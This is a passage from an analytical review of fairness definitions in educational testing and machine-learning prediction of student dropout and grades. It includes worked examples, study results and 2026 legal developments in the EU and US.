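Suppose success means an outcome above 0. The average outcome is 0 in the majority and −0.5 in the minority, so 50 percent of majority applicants and 31 percent of minority applicants would succeed if admitted. A college that admits the 100 highest scorers sets its cutoff at 0.71 and takes 96 majority applicants and 4 minority applicants. Under Thorndike's definition, the college must select each group in proportion to its success rate. The minority's success rate is 62 percent of the majority's, but its selection rate is less than a fifth of the majority's, so this use of the test does not meet the definition.

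The two definitions disagree because the groups differ by one standard deviation on the test but only half a standard deviation on the outcome. Few minority applicants score above a high cutoff, although many of those below it would succeed. Cole therefore proposed equal opportunity, which gives applicants who would succeed the same chance of selection in both groups. Thorndike's and Cole's rules both require a lower cutoff for the minority.

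| Rule | Majority selected (of 400) | Minority selected (of 100) | Chance of selection for those who would succeed: majority, minority | Expected successes among the 100 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 96 | 4 | 37%, 10% | 76 |
| Thorndike | 87 | 13 | 34%, 27% | 76 |
| Cole | 84 | 16 | 32%, 32% | 75 |

Moving from a single cutoff to Thorndike's rule reduces the number of successes by less than one per 100 places, because nine minority applicants with about a 58 percent chance of success replace nine majority applicants with about a 67 percent chance. The loss was larger in Cole's cases where the test predicted less well for the minority. In one of them, 81 percent of selected applicants would succeed if the college chose those most likely to succeed, compared with 75 percent under Cole's rule. But choosing those most likely to succeed admitted no minority applicants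 in that case, although 15.9 percent of them could have succeeded.

Individual applicants can still object to Thorndike's rule. Under it, the college rejects a majority applicant who scores 0.7 and has a 66 percent chance of success, but admits a minority applicant who scores 0.2 and has a 55 percent chance. Thorndike acknowledged that fairness to groups would always conflict with fairness to individuals with equal predictions.

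### Darlington's four correlations

Also in 1971, Richard Darlington wrote each of the competing definitions as a condition on the correlation between group and test score. Here r(G,Y) is the correlation between group and outcome across all applicants, and r(X,Y) is the correlation between test score and outcome. The last column uses r(G,Y) = 0.2 and r(X,Y) = 0.5.

| Definition of a fair test | Required correlation between group and score | Example |
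|---|---|---|
| Group adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome once the score is known (Cleary) | r(G,Y) / r(X,Y) | 0.40 |
| Group is as strongly related to the score as to the outcome (Thorndike) | r(G,Y) | 0.20 |
| Group has no relation to the score once the outcome is known | r(G,Y) × r(X,Y) | 0.10 |
| Group has no relation to the score | 0 | 0 |

The first three agree only if the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome. Oddly, under Cleary's condition, the worse a test predicts, the larger the group difference it must show to count as fair. If r(X,Y) fell to 0.2, the required correlation between group and score would be 1, and the score would only show which group a test-taker belonged to.

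Darlington concluded that a college should state openly how much it values admitting members of a group. The college chooses a number k, treats a minority student's outcome of Y as equal in value to a majority student's outcome of Y + k, and selects students on that basis. In Cole's example, k = 0.5 leads the college to admit 20 percent of each group, with about 74 expected successes among the 100 students.

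These proposals shifted the question of fairness from the test to how it is used. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, observed that a college can use a biased test fairly or an unbiased test unfairly. A developer who sells one test to many colleges can check whether it meets Cleary's definition, at least for the colleges studied, but Thorndike's and Cole's rules depend on each college's cutoffs and definition of success.

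### Petersen and Novick's critique

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued in 1976 that rules like Thorndike's are incoherent, because each has an equally reasonable counterpart that usually contradicts it. Thorndike compared the number of applicants selected with the number who would succeed, but one could just as well compare the number rejected with the number who would fail. In Cole's example, Thorndike's cutoffs select 43 applicants for every 100 who would succeed, in both groups. But for every 100 who would fail, they reject 157 majority applicants and only 125 minority applicants. The cutoffs are therefore fair by the first comparison and unfair to the majority by the second. When success rates differ, both versions can hold only if the college admits exactly as many people from each group as would succeed, which is impossible in the example because 231 applicants would succeed and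 there are only 100 places.

Petersen and Novick wanted colleges to maximise expected utility instead, by giving each possible result a value and choosing the cutoffs with the highest expected total. For example, a college that gains as much when a student succeeds as it loses when one fails should admit anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of success, if it has room. If it values a minority student's success one and a half times as much, the cutoff for that group falls to 40 percent. Colleges still have to decide what the values should be, but this method makes them explicit.

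Work on mathematical definitions of fair selection largely stopped after 1976. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked job applicants only against others in their own ethnic group, and in 1991 Congress banned the practice.

### Equal measurement

Under all these definitions except zero correlation, a test's fairness depends on a later outcome. Another approach is to check whether people with the same ability get the same scores on average, whatever their group. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance, and a test that has it can still fail Cleary's definition.

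Suppose ability averages 0 in the majority and −1 in the minority, with a variance of 1 in each group. A test score is ability plus random error, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25 in both groups. Among students who score 1, average ability is 0.8 in the majority and 0.6 in the minority, because a high score reflects more luck, on average, in a group with lower average ability. A single prediction line for both groups would therefore overpredict the ability of minority students. Subtracting 0.25 from every minority student's score would make one line fit both groups, so the test would satisfy Cleary's definition by underrating every minority student.

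Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, use a related result by Roger Millsap to argue that test developers should prefer equal measurement to equal prediction. A test that measures everyone equally well can still overpredict one group's performance, so overprediction like that at Cleary's third college is weak evidence that a test favours Black students. However, equal measurement does not produce equal error rates. They prove that if two groups have the same spread of ability but one has a higher average, a single cutoff gives suitable applicants from the higher group a better chance of selection.

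### Relevant and irrelevant differences

Whether a test measures fairly depends on what it is supposed to measure, which *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), calls the construct. Construct-relevant variance is the part of the differences in scores that comes from differences in the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance comes from anything else, such as the reading skill needed to answer a wordy mathematics question. The test developer ETS considers relevant content necessarily fair, while irrelevant content may or may not be. Fairness then depends heavily on how the developer defines the construct. For example, if a curriculum counts understanding word problems as part of mathematics, some of the reading skill becomes relevant.

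A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for equally able students in another. Checking for DIF can reveal irrelevant group differences in individual questions. To find DIF, researchers usually match students by their score on the test.

Take a mathematics question: "A merchant reduces an £80 coat by one quarter, then levies a £5 surcharge on the diminished price. What sum must the purchaser remit?" The answer is 80 − 20 + 5 = £65. These are invented results for 100 students whose first language is English and 100 English learners:

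| Score on the other questions | First-language speakers | Correct | English learners | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 8 (40%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Middle | 40 | 24 (60%) | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| High | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 64 (64%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

The total gap is 34 points. English learners do 20 points worse than first-language speakers with the same score on the other questions, and this part of the gap is DIF. The remaining 14 points come from the learners' lower scores on the rest of the test and may reflect a real difference in mathematics. Measuring DIF does not reveal its cause, so the developer would next try a plainer wording ("A shop takes a quarter off the price of an £80 coat, then adds £5. How much does the coat cost now?"). If the 20-point difference disappears, the wording was responsible.

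Now suppose an English reading test uses the same sentence and asks what "remit" means. To check for DIF, we should now compare students with equal reading scores. Suppose that 30, 60 and 90 percent of students with low, middle and high reading scores know the word, in both groups, and that the groups are spread over the three levels as before. Then 66 percent of first-language speakers and 45 percent of English learners answer correctly. Despite the 21-point gap, there is no DIF, because students who read equally well are equally likely to answer correctly, whichever group they are in. Knowing the word is part of what the reading test is meant to measure, but the need to know it contaminates scores on the mathematics test. A correlation between this knowledge and a student's first language cannot show whether the knowledge belongs in a test's score.

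### Bias in the yardstick

DIF analysis assumes that the score used to match students is fair. Suppose difficult wording lowers English learners' chances by 10 percentage points on every question of a 40-question mathematics test. A learner who would have scored 24 now scores 20, and the analysis matches this student with native speakers who score 20 and know less mathematics. The matched students do equally well on every question, so no question shows DIF although the whole test is biased.

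If instead the wording lowers learners' chances by 20 percentage points on half the questions and does not affect the other half, their total again falls by 4. Compared with first-language speakers who also score 20, learners do 10 percentage points worse on the wordy questions and 10 better on the plain ones. The analysis would then flag the plain questions as biased in the learners' favour. DIF can find questions that are unusual for a test, but detecting a bias common to all the questions requires outside evidence, such as results from a version in the students' first language.

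Prediction studies have the same weakness, since they treat the outcome as correct. In Cole's example, minority students' grades are half a standard deviation lower on average. If biased grading caused all of that difference, the common line would still hold and the test would still pass Cleary's definition. Thorndike's and Cole's rules also rely on recorded success, so in that case they would admit too few minority students. Thorndike warned that the debate had assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased outcome. Borsboom and colleagues point out that even without biased grading, the choice of which outcome to predict and when to measure it is partly arbitrary and can change whether a test is judged fair.

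### What machine learning restated

Hutchinson and Mitchell match the old criteria to the modern fairness measures. One of the old criteria, which Robert Linn described in 1973 but did not advocate, is that the success rate among those selected should be equal across groups.

| Criterion in testing | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|
| Cleary: one prediction line for all groups | Close to calibration by group |
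| Thorndike: selection in proportion to success | None in common use |
| Darlington: no correlation between group and score | Close to demographic parity |
| Cole: equal chance of selection for those who would succeed | Equal opportunity |
| Linn: equal success rates among those selected | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick: equal true positive and true negative rates | Equalized odds |

Petersen and Novick examined their criterion in 1976 but did not recommend it.

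Hutchinson and Mitchell found no counterpart to DIF in machine learning. Researchers had instead used adversarial methods to suppress features that correlate with group membership, which can give the opposite result. In the reading example, adversarial training would push a model to suppress information about whether a student knows the word "remit", while a DIF analysis would leave the question unchanged. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest comparing each input feature across groups among people with the same model output. This would apply matching to machine learning, but a biased model output would distort the comparison just as a biased total score distorts DIF analysis.

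*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts psychometric methods to the related task of finding groups for whom a model's errors are unusual. The method separates consistent errors, such as scoring non-native writers' essays too low, from erratic ones, where the model scores some of these essays accurately and others arbitrarily. It can also search along continuous characteristics such as age without first dividing them into bands. Debelak tested it on simulated data and census records, and used essay scoring only as an illustration. The method measures errors against recorded outcomes, so it would miss any bias that a model had learned from its human raters.

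## College dropout prediction with and without protected attributes

Cleary's definition of test bias depends on whether a student's group still helps to predict college results once we know the test score. Developers of dropout models face the same question with dozens of features instead of one score. Developers of many prediction models leave group membership out of the inputs to make the models fair. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes this practice as ineffective.

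Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested the effect of leaving out protected attributes at one of the largest public universities in the United States. The university has nearly 150,000 students, admits 86 percent of applicants and graduates 67 percent of its students. The data covered 93,457 residential students who entered in the autumns of 2012 to 2018 and 24,198 online students who entered from 2014 to 2018. Students who did not return the following autumn counted as dropouts. They made up 16.9 percent of residential students and 40.7 percent of online students.

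The researchers built 58 features from data the university had at the end of a student's first term. Four were the protected attributes: gender, first-generation college status, underrepresented minority status (defined as being neither Asian nor white) and high financial need (an expected family contribution below $5,500). The other 54 included age, high-school grades, test scores, transferred credits, part-time status, major and first-term course results. For each type of student, they trained logistic regression and gradient boosting models with and without the four attributes. They tested the models on students who entered in 2018, and set the cutoff so that the share of students flagged matched the dropout rate in earlier years.

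These are the results for gradient boosting, in percent:

| | Residential: with | Residential: without | Online: with | Online: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.9 | 83.9 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| Dropouts correctly flagged (recall) | 54.1 | 54.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Returning students correctly not flagged | 89.1 | 89.1 | 82.4 | 82.3 |

Logistic regression gave slightly worse results, and including the protected attributes changed them by at most 0.2 points. None of the differences was statistically significant. With 14,275 residential students in the test, a one-point change in accuracy would probably have shown up. Recall figures are less certain because they depend only on the roughly 2,100 students who dropped out, so the test could have missed a two-point change.

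The residential model is weak with or without the attributes. Its reported rates imply that about 15 percent of the test students dropped out, so predicting that every student would return is about 85 percent accurate, slightly better than the model. But that prediction finds no dropouts, while the model found just over half.

### The effect on fairness

Yu and colleagues compared accuracy, recall and the share of returning students correctly identified between the two groups defined by each attribute. Among residential students, all three measures differed between groups for all four attributes, with the largest gaps in recall. Including the attributes did not significantly change any of these gaps, but this finding is weaker evidence than the result for accuracy because the samples are smaller. For underrepresented minority students, for example, the gap in recall has a margin of error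 of roughly four points.

When Yu and colleagues ranked students by predicted risk, adding the attributes did have a small effect. Online students with low financial need moved up the list, towards higher risk, by an average of 105 places out of 6,939, while those with high need moved down by 60. Among residential students, first-generation status made the largest difference. First-generation students moved down by 62 places out of 14,275, and the others moved up by 27. Groups with lower dropout rates generally moved up, which slightly narrowed the gaps in predicted risk. The researchers report this as a marginal gain in fairness, and it is one of their reasons for recommending that models include the attributes.

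Adding need to the model lowered the predicted risk for online students with high need, even though they dropped out more often than those with low need (45.8 against 40.5 percent). The other features had already raised their predicted risk, apparently by slightly too much. Among students with similar records, those with high need seem to have been a little more likely to return.

Whether a narrower gap is fairer depends on what the university does with the list. If the students at the top get an adviser, adding financial need to the model shifts some of that help from poorer students to richer ones. This shift would be justified if the new ranking found more of the students who drop out, but recall barely changed.

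### Why deleting a column changes so little

The usual explanation is that the model can still infer the attribute from other features, which act as proxies. Yu and colleagues tested this by predicting each attribute from the remaining features. They measured success with McFadden's R², which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if the prediction is perfect. For gender, it was 0.159 among online students and 0.187 among residential students. The researchers judged that only gender was plausibly encoded in the other features, so proxies can explain only part of the result.

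The attributes were also weak predictors of dropout. A model that predicted dropout from all four and their combinations had an R² of only 0.006. Dropout rates differed between groups by only about two to four percentage points among residential students, and most students in every group returned.

An attribute can also be redundant without having a good proxy. Suppose 40 of 100 first-generation students and 20 of 100 other students have low first-term grades. In both groups, 40 percent of those with low grades drop out, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The dropout rates are 22 percent for first-generation students and 16 percent for the others. Grades are a poor proxy for group, since guessing a student's group from them would be right only 60 percent of the time. But group adds no predictive information to a model that already uses grades, so deleting the group column changes no prediction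 and leaves the six-point gap in average predicted risk.

A study of Virginia's community colleges by Bird and colleagues (2021) also found that leaving out such attributes changed performance by less than 1 percent, as Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) report in *Inside the Black Box*. The two settings are very different, which makes it more likely that the result holds elsewhere. However, leaving out these attributes reduces performance wherever group membership helps to predict the outcome once the rest of the record is known.

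### When the same record means different things

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, used US college data to argue that including applicants' race in a predictive model can make admissions both more efficient and more equitable, because the same feature can mean different things in different groups. A model without access to race has to treat each feature the same way for everyone, mostly according to what it means in the largest group.

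Suppose a college has 50 places and 100 applicants from two groups, A and B. In each group, half the applicants have strong test scores and ordinary grades, and the other half have ordinary test scores and strong grades. Test scores predict graduation better than grades in group A, but grades predict it better in group B, where few applicants could afford test coaching.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of graduating |
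|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong test scores | 40 | 70% |
| Group A, strong grades | 40 | 50% |
| Group B, strong test scores | 10 | 50% |
| Group B, strong grades | 10 | 70% |

A model that ignores group estimates a 66 percent chance of graduating for applicants with strong test scores and 54 percent for those with strong grades. The college therefore admits the 50 applicants with strong test scores, of whom about 33 will graduate. If the model uses group, the college instead admits applicants with strong test scores from group A and those with strong grades from group B, of whom about 35 will graduate. In both cases, the college admits 40 applicants from group A and 10 from group B. The gain comes entirely from choosing better within group B.

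If the college also wants to admit more people from group B, it can use a lower cutoff for that group. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) describe it as a general result that a preference for equity should change the rule for selecting people but not the prediction. Hiding group membership from the predictor, or constraining its training, may discard useful information. This is an argument against fairness penalties and adversarial debiasing, at least when the decision-maker is free to set the cutoffs.

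The argument depends on the model predicting the right outcome. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing a medical algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted their costs, which led to large racial disparities in who received extra care. A college that predicts whether students will return next autumn has a similar problem if some leave because they ran out of money, since even an accurate prediction would be a poor measure of who deserves a place.

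Gradient boosting can learn that a feature means different things in different groups, yet at the university that Yu and colleagues studied, adding protected attributes improved its performance by at most 0.2 points. Students there with similar records apparently had a similar risk of dropping out, whatever their group. The researchers suggest that the attributes might matter more at institutions with larger group differences in dropout. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* proposes another option, which is to collect more information about individuals in disadvantaged groups. In the example above, a better measure of preparation for college could substitute for knowing the group.

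### Racial gaps in predicting who earns a degree

Gándara and colleagues used a national US government survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. They predicted which of those who attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The models used 27 features, including race, family background, grades and characteristics of the high school. All four types of model were about 77 percent accurate.

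The table gives the results for one of them, a random forest. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 73% |
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 76% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 75% |

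The last column shows that overall accuracy is slightly lower for white students than for the other groups, although Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The groups differ in the kind of error the model makes. Among students who graduate, it more often wrongly predicts that Black and Hispanic students will not. Among students who do not graduate, it much more often wrongly predicts that white and Asian students will.

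Even a well-calibrated model would show some of this pattern because base rates differ between groups, but this model also exaggerated the differences. It predicted success for 84 percent of white students and 60 percent of Black students, a gap of 24 points, compared with 16 points in actual degree attainment. For Hispanic students, the predicted gap was 23 points and the actual gap was about 8. As in the British mathematics data, turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions may account for part of the exaggeration.

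The researchers then tried four ways to reduce the gaps:

- Reweighting had little effect on the random forest, though it worked better with linear models.
- The disparate impact remover changes the distributions of features such as native language and family composition so that they look more alike across groups. It helped, particularly for Black students, but did not equalise the rates of predicted success.
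- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains the model repeatedly, adjusting the weights of the training examples until a chosen fairness gap shrinks. It was the most effective method and reduced the gaps on all four of the study's fairness measures.
- The meta fair classifier reduced the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted success, and its results varied more from one split of the data to another.

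No method eliminated the gaps. One likely reason is that the software could handle only two groups, so the researchers had to combine Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one and white and Asian students into the other. A method can equalise results between these two groups while leaving differences within each.

Most of the methods lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 percent. The meta fair classifier appeared to raise it by 10 to 17 points, which is hard to believe because four carefully tuned models without any fairness requirement all reached only about 77 percent. An error in the procedure, such as information about the outcome leaking into the predictions, is more likely than a real gain of this size. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) restates the main findings, including that methods built into training work better than changes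 to the data, but it is a summary by two of the same researchers, not a replication.

### Five contested features

A developer who leaves out the sensitive attributes still has to decide which other features to keep. A useful check is whether a feature predicts dropout among students of the same group. Suppose 60 of 100 students in group A study part-time, and 30 percent of the group drop out whether they are part-time or not. In group B, 20 of 100 study part-time, and 15 percent drop out either way. In the combined data, 26 percent of part-time students drop out, compared with 20 percent of full-time students, but only because part-time students are more likely to be in group A. If part-time students dropped out more often within each group, the feature would help predict dropout even when the student's group was known.

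Yu and colleagues describe early college grades as among the best predictors of whether students stay, even after controlling for background. Using them is also easy to justify, because they record how a student is doing on the programme they might leave. High-school grades are less direct evidence, since schools differ in their standards and course offerings. Gándara and colleagues list teachers' racial bias among the barriers to success at school. A low grade can therefore result partly from unfair treatment and still correctly indicate that a student will need help.

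Admissions test scores allow a college to compare applicants from different schools, but they also reflect access to coaching and good teaching. *Efficacy vs Equity*, a study of Texas, found that SAT and ACT scores predict success in college. In simulation, however, adding these tests to an admissions policy based on class rank significantly reduced minority enrolment and barely improved college grades and four-year graduation rates. Test scores probably matter even less in a dropout model that already has first-term grades. A missing score can also be informative, because older and transfer students may never have taken the test. Yu and colleagues gave their models an indicator for missing scores, which could act as a proxy for age.

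Aid eligibility is the hardest case because it directly measures family income, itself a sensitive attribute, but also points to a cause of dropout that a college can address. Among residential students, 17.0 percent of those with high need dropped out, compared with 12.8 percent of the others. Eligibility can signal both higher and lower risk, since a lack of money may make a poor student more likely to drop out, while receiving a grant may make that student less likely to. A model that uses both the need and the grant can separate the two effects.

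Students who take few credits progress slowly and may already be struggling. But they may also have a job or children, so the number of credits partly reflects income, age and gender. Credits earned elsewhere are more ambiguous because they can come from Advanced Placement courses, which poorer schools are less likely to offer, or from an earlier college. A developer should at least enter these two kinds of credit separately, because they reflect different things about a student's background.

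**Enrolment status.** Only 12.9 percent of the residential students were part-time, compared with 77.2 percent of the online students, who were also older (27 on average, against just under 20). Part-time study may be a warning sign on campus, where it is unusual, but it is less informative about any one online student. Yu and colleagues trained separate models for the two settings, so the feature could have a different meaning in each. Transfer status raises the same issue, since 85.2 percent of the online students had transferred, compared with 31.8 percent of the residential ones.

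The source of the data can also affect fairness. Gándara and colleagues cite a study that compared several sources of student data. Every source except records of clicks on the course website led to too many wrong predictions of failure for at least one minority group. Clicks measure what a student is doing now and depend less on earlier schooling, but a student with a poor internet connection may click less.

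### Support and admission reverse the harm

The same prediction can help or harm a student depending on how a college uses it. If the college uses predictions to decide whom to admit, the harmful error is predicting failure for someone who would have graduated. The random forest made this error for 19 percent of Black graduates and 12 percent of white graduates, so using it for admissions would disadvantage Black applicants. Gándara and colleagues note that other researchers have advised against using such models for admissions at all.

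If the college instead offers tutoring to everyone the model predicts will fail, those Black students get help they may not need. The harmful error is then missing a student who will not graduate. The model missed 65 percent of white students who did not graduate, 73 percent of Asian ones and only 33 percent of Black ones, so the same predictions now disadvantage white and Asian students. A college should therefore reduce the gap in missed dropouts if it is offering support, and the gap in wrongly predicted failures if it is deciding on admission.

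Offering support can harm students if it changes how staff treat them. Gándara and colleagues warn that advisers may come to see minority students as likely to fail, and that course recommendation systems may steer these students towards less demanding subjects. The same flag from a model could lead to tutoring in a hard course or to advice to drop it, which are very different interventions.

### What the law allows

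Developers in the EU may now use data on characteristics such as ethnic origin to look for bias, under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows the use of such data only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Developers must limit re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document who has access, and not pass the data to anyone else. They must also record why they needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

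Article 4a covers both the developers of AI systems and the institutions that use them, whether or not the law classes the system as high-risk. It permits checks for bias but does not require them. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias and correct it, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), these rules will not apply to education until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the original date.

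The conditions apply to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not gender, family income or being a first-generation student. Of the four attributes that Yu and colleagues studied, only minority status would clearly fall under Article 4a, though general data protection law covers the rest. The requirement to delete the data is compatible with methods that use the attribute only in training, such as a fairness penalty. It would be harder to meet with group-specific thresholds, which need the attribute for every new student. A college that wanted to use ethnic origin only to make its predictions more accurate would probably need another legal basis.

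US federal policy has moved away from scrutinising unequal results. In July 2026, the Education Department announced that it would no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (Ma, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule, a key tool used to assess*). The change applies to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race or national origin. On 3 December, the department withdrew more than 100 guidance documents, including one from the Biden administration on AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). It called the documents "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*).

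Withdrawing guidance does not change the statute, and intentional discrimination remains illegal. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions in 2023, so an American college would take a legal risk by selecting applicants with the kind of predictor Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2018. Colleges now have a legal incentive to leave race out of their models, even where including it would make predictions more accurate for minority students. They also face less federal pressure to check whether the results differ by race.

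## Predicting grades, exam results and attention: what mitigation changes

At the university that Yu and colleagues studied, adding protected attributes to a dropout model barely changed its accuracy or fairness. But in *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction*, Jiang and Pardos (2021) found that adding students' race to a model that predicted course grades at the University of California, Berkeley, made it slightly more accurate and clearly less fair. Of the several methods they tried for making the model fairer, adversarial training worked best, by a small margin.

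### Course grades at Berkeley

The data covered 82,309 undergraduates and 1.97 million course enrolments from 2012 to 2019. The model, a recurrent neural network, predicted a student's grade in each current course. It processed the student's record one semester at a time, carrying forward a summary of earlier semesters. Jiang and Pardos trained it on enrolments up to summer 2018 and tested it on enrolments from autumn 2019. They counted a prediction as correct if it correctly identified whether the grade was in the A range or below it. About 56 percent of grades were in the A range.

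Because most grades are A's, an ordinary model learns to predict A's best, and its predictions are worse for groups that earn fewer of them. Jiang and Pardos therefore began with label balancing, which gives rarer grades more weight in training. With it, the models correctly predicted 74.9 percent of below-A grades, up from 73.1 percent, and 78.4 percent of A grades, down from 80.1 percent. Since A grades are more common, this works out to a loss of about 0.2 points in overall accuracy. Accuracy rose for all four underrepresented groups (Chicano/Latino, African American, Native American and Pacific Islander students).

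They then combined label balancing with each of four other strategies. The first weighted students so that every racial group had equal influence on training. The second gave more weight to groups with lower graduation rates. The third added race to the inputs, and the fourth trained the network against an adversary trained to predict race from the network's internal state. The table gives accuracy for each group in percent, followed by the gaps between the best and worst group in percentage points.

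| | Label balancing only | Graduation-rate weights | Equal group weights | Race as input | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76.5 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Asian | 77.6 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 77.3 |
| International | 76.3 | 76.0 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Chicano/Latino | 76.1 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| African American | 76.0 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| Native American | 78.0 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
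| Pacific Islander | 77.0 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gap in accuracy | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Gap in A grades found | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| Gap in lower grades found | 10.3 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 8.8 |

The adversary lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 76.86 to 76.81 percent. Jiang and Pardos call its results "by far the fairest", but most of the gaps between groups remained. Among Chicano/Latino students who earned an A, the model correctly predicted the grade for 70.3 percent without the adversary and 70.8 percent with it. For white students who earned an A, the figures were 80.1 and 80.3 percent.

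The largest improvement in fairness was in finding students who would get less than an A. About a third of it came from finding more of these students among white students, and the rest from finding fewer among Chicano/Latino students, for whom the rate fell from 81.0 to 80.0 percent. If the university used the model to offer tutoring, it would reach slightly fewer of the Chicano/Latino students who needed it. The smaller gap in accuracy is even weaker evidence of improvement. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set that has only 300 grades from Native American students, the group with the highest accuracy, and two more errors among those 300 account for the whole reduction.

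Small numbers also explain the striking result for Pacific Islander students under equal weights. The percentages fit 148 test grades, so the rise from 77.0 to 80.4 percent is five more correct predictions. Accuracy for every other group fell by 0.8 to 2.7 points, because training gave a great deal of weight to a group that makes up 0.2 percent of students. (The overall accuracy reported for this version, 76.93 percent, cannot be right, since accuracy was below 76 percent in every group but that one.)

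Adding race raised overall accuracy to 77.19 percent but widened every gap. The model now correctly identified 82.7 percent of white students' A grades but only 68.0 percent of their lower grades. For African American students, it identified fewer A grades than before and more of the lower ones. Its errors therefore followed the group averages more closely. Adding gender, family income, entry status and major strengthened this pattern. Jiang and Pardos also included these attributes in training but left them out at prediction, hoping the model would learn to separate group information from grades. Instead, it overestimated grades in every group. Training a separate model for each group lowered accuracy for all of them, so the records of other groups evidently contain useful information.

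### Training data that work like a cutoff

Label balancing at Berkeley mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?* that the racial mix of the training data can have the same effect. They predicted whether American students would be in the top half in ninth-grade mathematics, without using race as an input, and compared white and Asian students with Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Their larger dataset came from a national survey of more than 20,000 students at 940 high schools.

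A random forest was 75.0 percent accurate both for white and Asian students and for Black, Hispanic and Native American students, but its error rates differed widely between the two groups. Among students who did not reach the top half, it wrongly predicted success for 30.4 percent of the first group and 17.6 percent of the second. Among those who did, it wrongly predicted failure for 20.9 percent of the first group and 37.1 percent of the second. A school that used the model to assign students to advanced mathematics would therefore turn away more than a third of the Black, Hispanic and Native American students capable of reaching the top half.

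The researchers then varied the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the training data from zero to 100 percent, while keeping the total number of students constant. As the share rose, the false positive rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 and the false negative rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, in both groups. Accuracy in each group changed by no more than five points. The eleven models had almost identical ROC curves, so they ranked students in nearly the same way and differed mainly in how often they predicted success. Training data with more Black, Hispanic and Native American students contained fewer students from the top half, which made the models less likely to predict success for students in either group.

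The gaps were smallest when the training data contained only white and Asian students. Jeong and colleagues present choosing the mix of students as a way to reduce unfairness while losing little accuracy. But a developer could get much the same result by lowering the cutoff, without throwing away data. Part of the reduction is automatic, because if a model predicted success for everybody, no capable student would be turned away and both gaps would be zero. A school with few places in its advanced class could not use such a model.

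Jeong and colleagues also tested the effect of removing features. All the inputs together predicted a student's racial group with 71 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for always guessing the larger group. In one test, they removed the five features that revealed most about race: first language, family income, one parent's marital status, and the other parent's education and occupation. In another, they removed every socioeconomic feature and all the parents' survey answers. Each cell of the table lists the figure for white and Asian students first.

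| Features used | Accuracy | Predicted to be in top half | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except race | 75.0, 75.0 | 58.0, 34.7 | 30.4, 17.6 | 20.9, 37.1 |
| Without five proxies | 74.9, 74.4 | 55.8, 37.8 | 27.9, 20.5 | 22.9, 33.9 |
| Without all socioeconomic and parent features | 70.8, 71.2 | 52.4, 37.8 | 28.9, 23.1 | 29.4, 38.0 |

In reality, 57 percent of white and Asian students and 38 percent of Black, Hispanic and Native American students were in the top half, a gap of 19 points. The original model predicted a gap of 23 points. Removing the five proxies reduced the predicted gap to 18 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points in one group and 0.6 in the other. Removing all information about the family lowered accuracy by about four points. The gaps narrowed again, but the model underestimated 38.0 percent of the capable Black, Hispanic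 and Native American students, more than the original model had.

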